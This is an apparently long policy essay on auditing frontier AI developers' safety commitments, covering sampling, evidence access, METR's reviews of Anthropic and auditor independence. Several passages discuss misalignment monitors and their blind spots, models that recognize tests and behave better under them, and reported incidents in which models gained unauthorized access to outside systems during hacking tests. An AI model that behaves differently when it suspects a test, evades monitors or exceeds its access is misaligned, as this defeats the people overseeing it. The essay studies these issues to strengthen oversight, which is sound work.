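Some controls produce thousands of records a year, such as staff decisions on whether to suspend accounts that a filter has flagged. A reviewer can read only some of them. Suppose a share *p* of the decisions deviate from the rules and the reviewer draws *n* at random. Each draw has a chance of 1 − *p* of being compliant, so the chance that all of them are compliant is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one deviation is what remains:

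P(detect) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of decisions deviate, a random sample of 25 contains at least one deviation about 72% of the time, and a sample of 59 does about 95% of the time. Detecting rarer deviations as reliably takes much larger samples.

| Records sampled | 10% deviate | 5% deviate | 1% deviate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93% | 72% | 22% |
| 59 | 99.8% | 95% | 45% |
| 299 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

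A sample of 59 decisions with no deviations is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 5% of all decisions deviate, but poor evidence that none do. If 100 of a company's 10,000 decisions broke the rules, a random sample of 59 would include none of them more than half the time.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every deviation in the sample. If the reviewer spots only half of them, the effective rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 59 is about 78%. The sample also has to be random across the whole year. Homewood and colleagues warn of "review-time behavior", in which employees change their habits around expected review dates. A sample from the month of the visit would mostly measure those changed habits.

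Reviewers should check every instance of a rare event, such as a model release, rather than a sample. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 figure of one major release about every 110 days, or three to four a year. If a company skipped a required test on one of four releases, a reviewer who checked two at random would have a 50% chance of missing it. Even if releases now come twice as often, a reviewer could manage to read the full file on all of them, about seven a year.

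The number of events is one reason, and the harm a single error can do is another. An error rate is useful when one error does limited harm, as with a single wrongly handled account. One release of a dangerous model could cause the catastrophe the framework exists to prevent, so three correct releases do not make up for a fourth that is wrong. Releases also differ, so a careful process for a small update is little evidence of a careful process for a new model built under a deadline.

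The same reasoning applies to other rare and serious decisions. Gomez and colleagues' list of what an auditor can test includes release gates (points where named people must approve a release), the escalation of concerns to senior staff and the power to override a safeguard. A reviewer should read every override. The reviewer should also always test the control that stops a dangerous release, although it is reasonable to select less important controls at random.

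### Vague commitments

A larger sample does not help a reviewer check a commitment that has no clear meaning. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 version of Anthropic's policy under which the company "may" ask outside experts for advice before its final decisions on capabilities and safeguards, so it complies whether or not it asks. Google wrote in the same year that it expected its concrete security measures to change substantially, but did not specify what would prompt a change. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework as speculative.

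Homewood and colleagues would fix such language by stating conditions and assigning responsibility. Anthropic could specify when it must consult experts. Google could state which sources it will watch for better security practices, how it will choose among those practices, and who must implement them.

A reviewer cannot rewrite a vague framework, but internal documents sometimes supply the missing detail to test against. Where they don't, the reviewer and the company should agree on a reading before anyone looks at the evidence, and the report should state it. Otherwise both will be tempted to choose the reading that fits what happened. Some commitments have no defensible reading. Anthropic's current policy, for example, calls for "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes to its safeguards do not significantly increase risk. A reviewer could document the attempt but would have no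 standard for judging its strength. Homewood and colleagues allow reviewers to report in such cases that they could not determine compliance, which is more honest than reporting that the company complied.

### When the framework changes during the year

Anthropic put five new versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, so a review of that year would have to test each decision against the version in force when it was made. Until July 8, for instance, the company had to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since then, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic explained that some information was sensitive enough to need tighter limits inside a growing company, which is a fair reason. If the company gave a report to 250 people and withheld it from other cleared staff, it would have deviated from the policy in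 June but complied with it in August. A reviewer who looked only at the latest version would miss such a deviation in June.

The larger change came in February, when Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause implied in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). If it had deployed a model in January whose risks it considered unacceptable, a reviewer would have had strong grounds to report a material deviation. After the February change, a reviewer would have to find the same deployment compliant, provided the company published a risk report explaining why the benefits justified the risks. If its case rested heavily on what rivals were doing, the company would also need the approval of its board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

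Anthropic's older promise was weaker than it looked. As Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and they reasonably defend the new policy by arguing that candor about its limits is better than a commitment the company would not keep.

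Before the February rewrite, Anthropic's policy required it to make a full argument that it had contained the risks once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but conceded that the judgment was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later, the new version removed both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, so the public still had some information. But a reviewer who correctly checked Anthropic's compliance with each version would find nothing wrong, and could easily fail to mention that the hardest test had been removed.

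Conduct can also be better than the text requires. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped the commitment that might have required the pause. A compliance reviewer would give the company no credit for pausing, and would find no breach if it ended the pause the next day.

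Reviewers can deal with part of this problem by listing every commitment the company has removed or weakened since the last review. An Illinois auditor can start from the developer's published justifications for material changes, though the Illinois General Assembly did not require them to be convincing. Brundage and colleagues add that audit findings should state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Gomez and colleagues expect tests of a model's behavior to go out of date quickly as people find new ways around its safeguards, but they expect findings about who has authority to decide to last longer.

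### Does compliance review reward vague promises?

Critics can fairly object that a compliance review punishes the developers that promise most. One company might promise to test each new model for hacking ability within 14 days, using the tools a real attacker would use, and finish one test two days late. Another might promise "appropriate" testing "in a timely manner" and test nothing for five months. The reviewer would report a deviation by the first company but might report none by the second, which gives the first company a reason to adopt vaguer wording the next year.

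Some evidence suggests that companies respond this way. After its 2024 self-review, Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility in its policies and better tracking of compliance. No outside auditor or legal penalty was involved, and both would strengthen the motive to seek flexibility. Precise thresholds create a similar problem. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because the consequences were so burdensome.

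Companies may be able to make precise promises more safely if they attach conditions, but a conditional commitment helps a reviewer only when an outsider can check the condition. Anthropic now promises to delay development as needed if it leads the field in highly capable models and has no strong argument that it has contained the risk. It makes a similar promise if all its relevant competitors have strong protections. These conditions depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. A checkable commitment would be "If the model scores above 60% on this test, we will not release it until these three safeguards pass."

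An easier remedy is for reviewers to report which commitments they cannot test. Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to identify the commitments that need clearer definition. If reviewers reported that a company had met 22 of its 40 commitments, broken two and worded the other 16 too loosely to check, the vague wording would itself embarrass the company. Illinois auditors could start doing this in 2028, since their reports must already recommend improvements. The developer could ignore the advice, but its customers and the attorney general could see that it had.

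Minimum standards would remove more of the incentive, because a company could not avoid a duty by leaving it out of its framework. The broader audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would apply such outside standards. But many of the industry's best practices are still unsettled, and a standard that requires today's tests could be out of date within a year.

Adequacy review answers the objection most directly because a reviewer who asks whether the safeguards are good enough has no reason to favor a company that promised less. Anthropic's policy provides for something close to this, in which outside experts read a risk report with few or no redactions and publish their disagreements. That review is required only if the Trust requests it, or if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and either its own leaders or the Trust judge the public report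 to be heavily redacted. An adequacy review that a regulator could start, or that the law required every year, would not depend on the company's judgment in this way.

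## What evidence reviewers and regulators need

Once a reviewer and a company agree on what a commitment means, the reviewer has to find out whether the company kept it. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible sources of evidence into four tiers and rate how confidential each source is.

| Tier | Sources and their confidentiality | What they can establish | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Public statements (public); organization charts and signed statements by managers (low); board minutes, interviews with executives and earlier internal reviews (medium) | Who is responsible for what, and what the company intends to do | Whether anyone does it |
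| Procedural | Process documents and internal reports (low); system documentation, approval emails, request tickets and interviews with the people who run each process (medium) | That a process exists and that staff followed it on a given date | Unwritten habits and workplace culture |
| Operational | Questions to outside parties (low); staff interviews, casual conversations and meetings (medium); staff messages and walkthroughs of a task from start to finish (high) | How people work from day to day | Whether the technical safeguards work |
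| Technical | Use of the public model (public); test results, monitoring systems, logs, the reviewer's own tests, training details and protected access to the weights (high) | Whether models and safeguards perform as the company claims | Why people made the decisions they did |

Only eight of the 24 sources get the "high" rating, and all eight are operational or technical. One is the model's design and training process, and another is its weights. Developers guard these two most closely, and a compliance reviewer rarely needs either. Reviewers can get some useful evidence with almost no loss of secrecy for the company. For example, if a developer states that a university laboratory checked its biological-weapons tests, the reviewer can ask the laboratory.

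Homewood and colleagues suggest using only structural sources for a minimal review, structural and procedural sources plus staff interviews for an intermediate one, and all four tiers for a comprehensive one. A minimal review would not be enough in Illinois, where the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, because an organization chart can't show whether a control operates. An intermediate review would catch most skipped steps and missing signatures, but it would not show whether a filter blocks what it is supposed to block.

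### Five claims and the evidence that tests them

A reviewer does not need every tier for every commitment. The table below gives a reasonable minimum for five claims like those in frameworks.

| Claim | Least evidence that would test it | What the reviewer can usually do without |
|---|---|---|
| "We evaluated the model before release" | Dated results, the release log, and the tools and settings that staff used in the tests | Training data and training methods |
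| "Safeguards were in place before release" | A list of every route to the model, the date on which staff switched on the filters for each, test results for the filters and a sample of logs | The weights and the content of most conversations |
| "The weights are protected to the stated level" | A list of people and machines with access, access logs, a walkthrough and the results of a simulated attack | The weights |
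| "The right people accepted the remaining risk" | Minutes, the papers those people had read, and separate interviews with a decision-maker and a critic of the decision | Most technical detail |
| "We monitor internal use for misbehavior" | The share of activity that the monitors cover, their results on planted cases, and examples of what they missed | The commercial purpose of the monitored work |

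The list of routes in the second row matters because a filter can be on for one route and off for another. Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reviewer who tested only the public product could have found every filter working and missed all of these chats. The reviewer should therefore begin by listing everyone who can reach the model, including staff, contractors, cloud partners and outside testers. Whether turning filters off for contractors breaches a framework depends on the framework's wording, since a promise about "deployed" models may not cover them. For most of the log sample, the reviewer needs only the time, the route and whether the filter ran.

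Protection of the weights is harder to test. A skilled thief leaves few traces, so a clean access log is weak evidence of security, and a simulated attack is better. Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security. Such certificates can save the reviewer some work, but a company can meet a general standard and still fall short of the security level its own framework requires, so the reviewer has to compare the standard with the framework.

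To assess how a release was approved, reviewers and regulators need the documents the decision-makers received as much as the record of who signed off. If those documents were a two-page summary that left out the worst test result, the minutes will show an orderly decision even though the people who made it did not know what they were accepting. Someone who argued against the release is most likely to mention the omission.

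A reviewer can test monitoring by planting known examples of misbehavior among ordinary records and counting how many the monitors flag. If they flag 40 out of 50, they miss about a fifth of cases like those. The reviewer should write the examples, because a company's own staff will tend to think of the cases they built the monitors to catch.

### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

A recent review shows how much evidence on monitoring can change a reviewer's mind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in eight parts that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. One part is that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that severe, widespread misalignment would very likely have been noticed. A third relies on safeguards, including isolated test environments,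 reviews of code changes and automated monitors that check records of internal use afterwards.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw the internal version of the report but no other company evidence, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after the company commented but kept its conclusions.

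Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and on training meant to keep the models aligned. They also judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that a higher risk would have been detected. A conclusion that rests on limited capabilities will weaken as the models improve, unless the other evidence gets stronger.

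The internal version included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the redactions had made Anthropic look better on this point, whatever its reasons for them. The reviewers could not measure how much weaker the monitoring was, because they saw only the examples Anthropic had put in its own report. A random sample of missed cases would have given them more information.

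Some redactions matter less. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, reading five passages missing from the public version and receiving answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. An outsider cannot tell whether the redactions in a public report matter unless the reviewer is free to say so.

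Most of the October review was an adequacy review. It examined questions about safety, namely whether the risk was low and whether the argument established that. Anthropic could have followed every procedure in its policy and still received the same criticism. The evidence on monitoring could also be used in a compliance review. If a company promised in its framework that its monitors would catch a certain share of misbehavior, or cover all internal use, the withheld examples would help show whether it had kept that promise. In Illinois, they would also be relevant to the ban on materially misleading statements about risk management.

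In May, METR (2026) had found a smaller but more clear-cut problem in Anthropic's February case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Any competent auditor could check the count for accuracy, but judging how much such a survey proves takes expertise in AI.

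### What eleven weeks of access added

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more evidence than the misalignment review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between mid-August and late October, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

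The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, they agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

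That second finding comes closer to compliance review, because crossing a threshold can trigger duties under the company's policy. The wording of the public report shows why access to the private version mattered. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but readers would not have guessed from it that the company was so close to the threshold.

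Even this access had limits. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

These reviews differed greatly in how much they relied on the company's own claims, but a reader who sees only "METR agreed that the risk was low" would not know that. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences clear.

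| Level | Access and assumptions | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems | Feasible now; the best practice in AI as of January 2026 and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
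| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out deception serious enough to change the findings | Not yet feasible |

By this description, METR's misalignment review belongs near the bottom because it depended on a document the company wrote. The eleven-week assessment has some features of AAL-2, including internal data and interviews, but it covered only one subject. On October 15, while that assessment was still under way, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". That access could support an AAL-2 audit if the team is allowed to examine security and decision-making as well as individual models.

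Ruling out deception is much harder than finding mistakes. An auditor would have to know that the company's records are genuine and complete, and that the model being tested is the one staff and customers use. Interviews and documents cannot establish this if enough people coordinate their answers.

Computing power offers one possible check, because a company cannot train a hidden model without chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and typically gets 40% of that in practice. Its logs account for 92% of all chip time in a year. The missing 8% equals 8,000 chips running all year, or about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds:

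8,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 10²⁶ operations

That is enough to train a model at the legal threshold for a frontier developer, so an auditor who accepted a gap of 8% as a bookkeeping error could miss a frontier model. To close the gap, the auditor would need an independent count of the chips and a record of their use that the company could not have altered. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund the research that AAL-3 and AAL-4 require, and they want the leading companies to try early versions.

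The absence of AAL-4 is a poor reason to delay compliance audits. A determined liar could defeat an AAL-2 audit, but most of the lapses known so far seem to come from haste, optimism or poor record-keeping, and an AAL-2 auditor can find such lapses. The audit report should state the level so that readers don't take an AAL-2 audit as a guarantee that the company was honest.

Records can also be incomplete when nobody intends to deceive. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests after learning that its models might have reached the open internet. In July, it reported three incidents in which models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In August, assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organization, led staff to find a set that the search had missed.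 It contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four known ones about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so this one probably catches more than half. But all four came from tests by the same outside partner, with the same faulty setup, so the search may still miss other kinds of incidents. A reviewer could check this by planting incidents of other kinds and running the search again.

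### Staff who hold back

Interviews can supply what documents leave out, but only if employees speak freely. Homewood and colleagues identify several reasons why they might not. Employees may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or think that nothing will change. Their pay may depend on a release going ahead. They may worry about breaching any confidentiality agreements they have signed, or that a record showing the company knew of a danger and did nothing could strengthen a later negligence claim. A reviewer who reads staff messages can make this worse, because employees may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

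A reviewer who interviews too few people can also miss misconduct. Suppose three people in a department of 100 know that a colleague altered a test result. If the reviewer interviews fifteen people at random, the chance of meeting at least one of the three is about 39%, and that person still has to decide to speak. If managers choose the fifteen, the chance could be close to zero. The reviewer should therefore choose whom to interview, speak to them without a manager or company lawyer present, and give everyone in the department an anonymous way to report concerns. Homewood and colleagues also recommend that companies protect whistleblowers and explain what their confidentiality agreements allow.

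Anonymous surveys reach more people than interviews, but METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey applies to them too. Answers to a question such as "Do you have concerns about safety?" will be hard to interpret. A more useful question is "Since January, have you seen anyone release a model, or change a safeguard, without a required approval?"

### Documents without people

A reviewer given thousands of company files may still be unable to understand them. METR found that much of the redacted evidence in its autumn assessment had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together. A training chart may show a sudden jump because a model improved, staff changed the test, or someone fixed a bug. An outsider could spend a week without finding the cause, which the person who ran the experiment may be able to explain in two minutes.

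METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already drew on internal documents, written answers and staff interviews, so this kind of access has a precedent. Written answers commit the company to a position, but its lawyers and managers can polish them. In an interview, the reviewer can follow up immediately. For important points, a good reviewer will use both and check the answers against a record that neither the interviewee nor the legal team wrote.

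The reviewer also needs to search the company's records directly, or at least to see an index of what exists. Anthropic's missing transcripts were outside the set that staff had first thought relevant, so a reviewer given only that set could have read all of it without learning of the fourth incident.

### Models that recognize a test

Technical evidence can mislead reviewers because a model can sometimes infer from the wording of a task, the software around it or the name of an account that it is being tested, and may then behave better than usual. Financial auditors never face this problem. Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its August report and acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

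An invented example shows the size of the possible error. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of tasks that it recognizes as tests, and it recognizes 80% of the reviewer's tests. The reviewer will observe misbehavior at this rate:

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%

The reviewer would report about a quarter of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would make the result more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

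Reviewers can reduce the problem of models suspecting a test by using ordinary accounts and tasks copied from real work, and by comparing the results with logs of actual use. Using the same recognizable tasks at every company makes the problem worse. Reviewers can also read a model's raw reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, though it may suspect one without writing that down. The four companies in METR's spring exercise gave the evaluators such reasoning.

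What a model believes about its situation can also affect how a reviewer should interpret misconduct. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but Claude was attacking real systems. If it believed the instructions, the main failure was the faulty setup. Continuing after working out that the systems were real would be much stronger evidence of misalignment. A compliance reviewer can establish from the configuration records that the company failed to isolate its tests. Deciding what the model believed is much harder, and the reviewer should report a range of interpretations if the transcripts support more than one.

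### What a regulator needs in order to rely on the review

The reviewer needs raw evidence, and a regulator mostly needs to know whether the reviewer handled that evidence well. Copying the whole file to a government office would spread the secrets further and bury a small staff in material. But a regulator who receives only a conclusion cannot tell a rigorous review from a friendly one. To rely on a review, or to challenge it, the regulator needs:

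- the methods, including which version of the framework the reviewer used, how the reviewer read its vague terms, and how many records the reviewer sampled and by what rule;
- every material deviation, with the evidence for it, the company's explanation and any disagreement between the two sides;
- the limits on access, including requests that the company refused, people the reviewer could not interview and redactions that affected the conclusions;
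- access to the working papers, meaning the reviewer's notes, sample lists, test settings and results;
- the power to question the reviewer and the company's staff.

METR's handling of access limits is a good model. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A regulator reading that table would know what to ask before learning any trade secrets.

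Working papers let the regulator repeat part of the review. Suppose a reviewer graded 300 filter records as compliant and was wrong about 30 of them. A regulator who rechecked 20 at random would have a nearly 90% chance of finding at least one error. The recheck would take perhaps a day, and an official could do it at the reviewer's office without taking copies.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outsiders can tell competent evaluators from lenient ones only if evaluators explain their evidence and methods. Cotra adds that METR's report on an incident at Hugging Face, an AI company, included an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and the code. Omitting them is reasonable for a public report, but a regulator who wants to challenge such a finding would need both, since a small change in a prompt can change what a model does.

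Cotra wants much of this evidence to be public so that rival companies can copy good safety practices and independent scientists can form their own views. She also thinks companies' claims about the loss of human control over AI are still too imprecise to verify, and that investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. This is a strong objection to treating a compliance review as proof of safety, but a weaker one to checking whether a company ran a test on time or switched on a filter. A regulator with confidential access could judge the reviewer's competence, but could not provide the wider scientific scrutiny that Cotra wants.

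The power to ask questions matters most when a reviewer's finding is important but vague. After METR's October review, an official would want to know what the withheld examples of monitoring failures had in common, whether Anthropic had fixed the cause, and how many similar cases the monitors had missed. The reviewers could answer the first question from what they had read, but the other two would require more information from Anthropic and a new sample of its records.

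## Who does the review and who pays for it

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or contracted with people who understand frontier model safety. No existing profession combines that knowledge with a background in compliance audits and a record of keeping secrets. Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm as possible reviewers in 2025.

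| Reviewer | AI expertise | Compliance review experience | Ability to handle secrets | Public reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | Low | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation organizations (METR, Apollo Research) | High | Low | Medium | High |
| Consulting firms (Accenture, McKinsey) | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI audit firms (BABL AI, Holistic AI) | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
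| Security auditors (NCC Group, Mandiant) | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
| Law firms (Latham & Watkins, Freshfields) | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The Big Four accounting firms audited every company in the S&P 500 in 2017, and they also work for banks and defense clients. But Homewood and colleagues doubt that these firms would find so small a market attractive, or that their experienced partners know enough about AI. The specialist AI audit firms mostly examine products, such as hiring software, that are built on other companies' models, and their usual clients have never needed bank-level security.

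The evaluation organizations have changed most since 2025. Reviewing Anthropic gave METR's staff practice in testing a company's claims against internal evidence, although most of that work was adequacy review. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It also disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organization that holds the secrets of several rival developers should expect more capable attackers.

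Law firms are good at gathering evidence through interviews, and attorney-client privilege can protect what they find. That suits a company that wants private advice, but it could be a drawback in an audit required by law, because the company might use privilege to keep the auditor's notes from the state. Mandiant, one of the security firms, belongs to Google. The Illinois rules would bar it from auditing Google, and Google's rivals would be unlikely to want it as their auditor.

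The obvious answer is a joint team, and Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a Big Four firm with an evaluation organization, which would fill the largest gap in each. The developer could hire the firms separately, hire a consortium, or hire one firm that subcontracts to the others. Subcontracting best fits Illinois's requirement that a lead auditor sign the report, because one firm would be responsible for all of it. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team and cannot audit a role it does not match. That is probably more than a compliance review needs, since checking whether a test took place takes less expertise than designing it.

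### Who is preparing to do the Illinois audits

Section 10 of the Illinois Act requires no license or registration, so there is no official list of auditors. The most likely auditors are the organizations that developers already work with. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and by October was in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI has a group of four outside assessors. These arrangements are not Illinois audits, but they give the organizations useful practice, as will the audits that six companies have promised the White House.

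Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complained that the Act requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. Three trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, had opposed the bill for a similar reason, calling the audit premature without certified auditors, auditing methods or accepted safety standards. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* calls this argument weak because the audit duty does not begin until 2028, which leaves time to prepare.

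Mandatory review would probably increase the number of auditors, because firms rarely build a service that nobody has to buy, and a legal deadline gives them a reason to start. In September 2026, Anthropic and Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI. But critics are right that frontier AI has no generally accepted auditing standards yet. Early auditors will largely set their own standards while working for clients who would prefer lenient ones.

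### Why a paid reviewer leans toward leniency

Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors' desire to keep large clients can make their reviews too positive, particularly in a concentrated market. Small firms are more exposed because one client may supply much of their revenue. Losing one of three equal clients would cut an auditor's income by a third, compared with 1% if it had a hundred.

An auditor has more reason to be lenient if it also sells other services to the developer. Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year in profit from auditing a developer and $10 million from consulting for it. If a harsh report ends the relationship, the firm loses $11 million a year, rather than the $1 million it would lose if it only did the audit.

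A company can also get a lenient review without anyone being dishonest. Imagine a borderline lapse that each of five honest firms has a 60% chance of calling material, independently of the others. If the company can sound out all five before it hires one, the chance that at least one would let the lapse pass is:

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

With a single firm picked at random, the chance is 40%. The company gains the difference simply by choosing.

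Auditors also have a reason to be strict, which is to protect their reputation. Companies like to hire auditors whom outsiders trust, and an auditor caught in a fraud can lose its business. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed as a result. The threat to reputation works best when failures come to light. Enron could not hide that it had run out of money, but a developer that skips a safety test may suffer no consequence for years, in which case nobody learns that the auditor missed it.

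### How well the Illinois safeguards work

Illinois's main protections are that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer may not make any payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results.

The second rule bars developers from paying auditors a bonus for a clean report. But it still lets a developer hire a different auditor the next year, and most of the pressure on auditors comes from worry about not being renewed.

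The first rule clearly covers shares, but what else it covers is uncertain because the Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". It is unclear, for example, whether Accenture could audit Anthropic in Illinois. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Nine months later, Anthropic made Accenture one of its evaluators, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading work on alignment and safeguards (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture could probably audit Anthropic if "financial interest" means owning shares or debt, but could not if it includes a large business that depends on the other company's success.

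The broader reading is closer to the purpose of the rule, but it would shrink an already small pool of auditors. Anthropic also names Deloitte and PwC as partners that help large companies use Claude, so the broader reading could rule out half of the Big Four. The attorney general could settle the question with guidance before 2028. Sensible guidance would let a firm audit a developer whose models it uses as an ordinary customer, but not one whose products it sells or installs.

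The audit report must list the conflicts of interest of the staff involved. Read literally, this covers an auditor whose spouse works for the developer but may not cover the audit firm's own consulting contracts. Section 10 also doesn't limit how many years the same auditor can serve or require a waiting period before an auditor takes a job with the developer. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a favorable auditor.

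Reviewers can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they review. METR took no payment for its long autumn assessment of Anthropic, but SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) answers its title question with a flat no. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

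METR's public criticism of Anthropic's monitoring is some evidence against capture, because a captured reviewer would be unlikely to have published it. The objection about authority is harder to answer. The Illinois Act would help by making the audit compulsory, but the developer could still replace an auditor it disliked.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on reviewers paid by the companies they review comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, described a two-year trial there with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

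- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool;
- they sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit;
- in the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy, judged by those repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the plant emitted. For particulate matter, they reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit, when about 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The same auditors behaved differently under the two systems, so the improvement did not come from replacing auditors.

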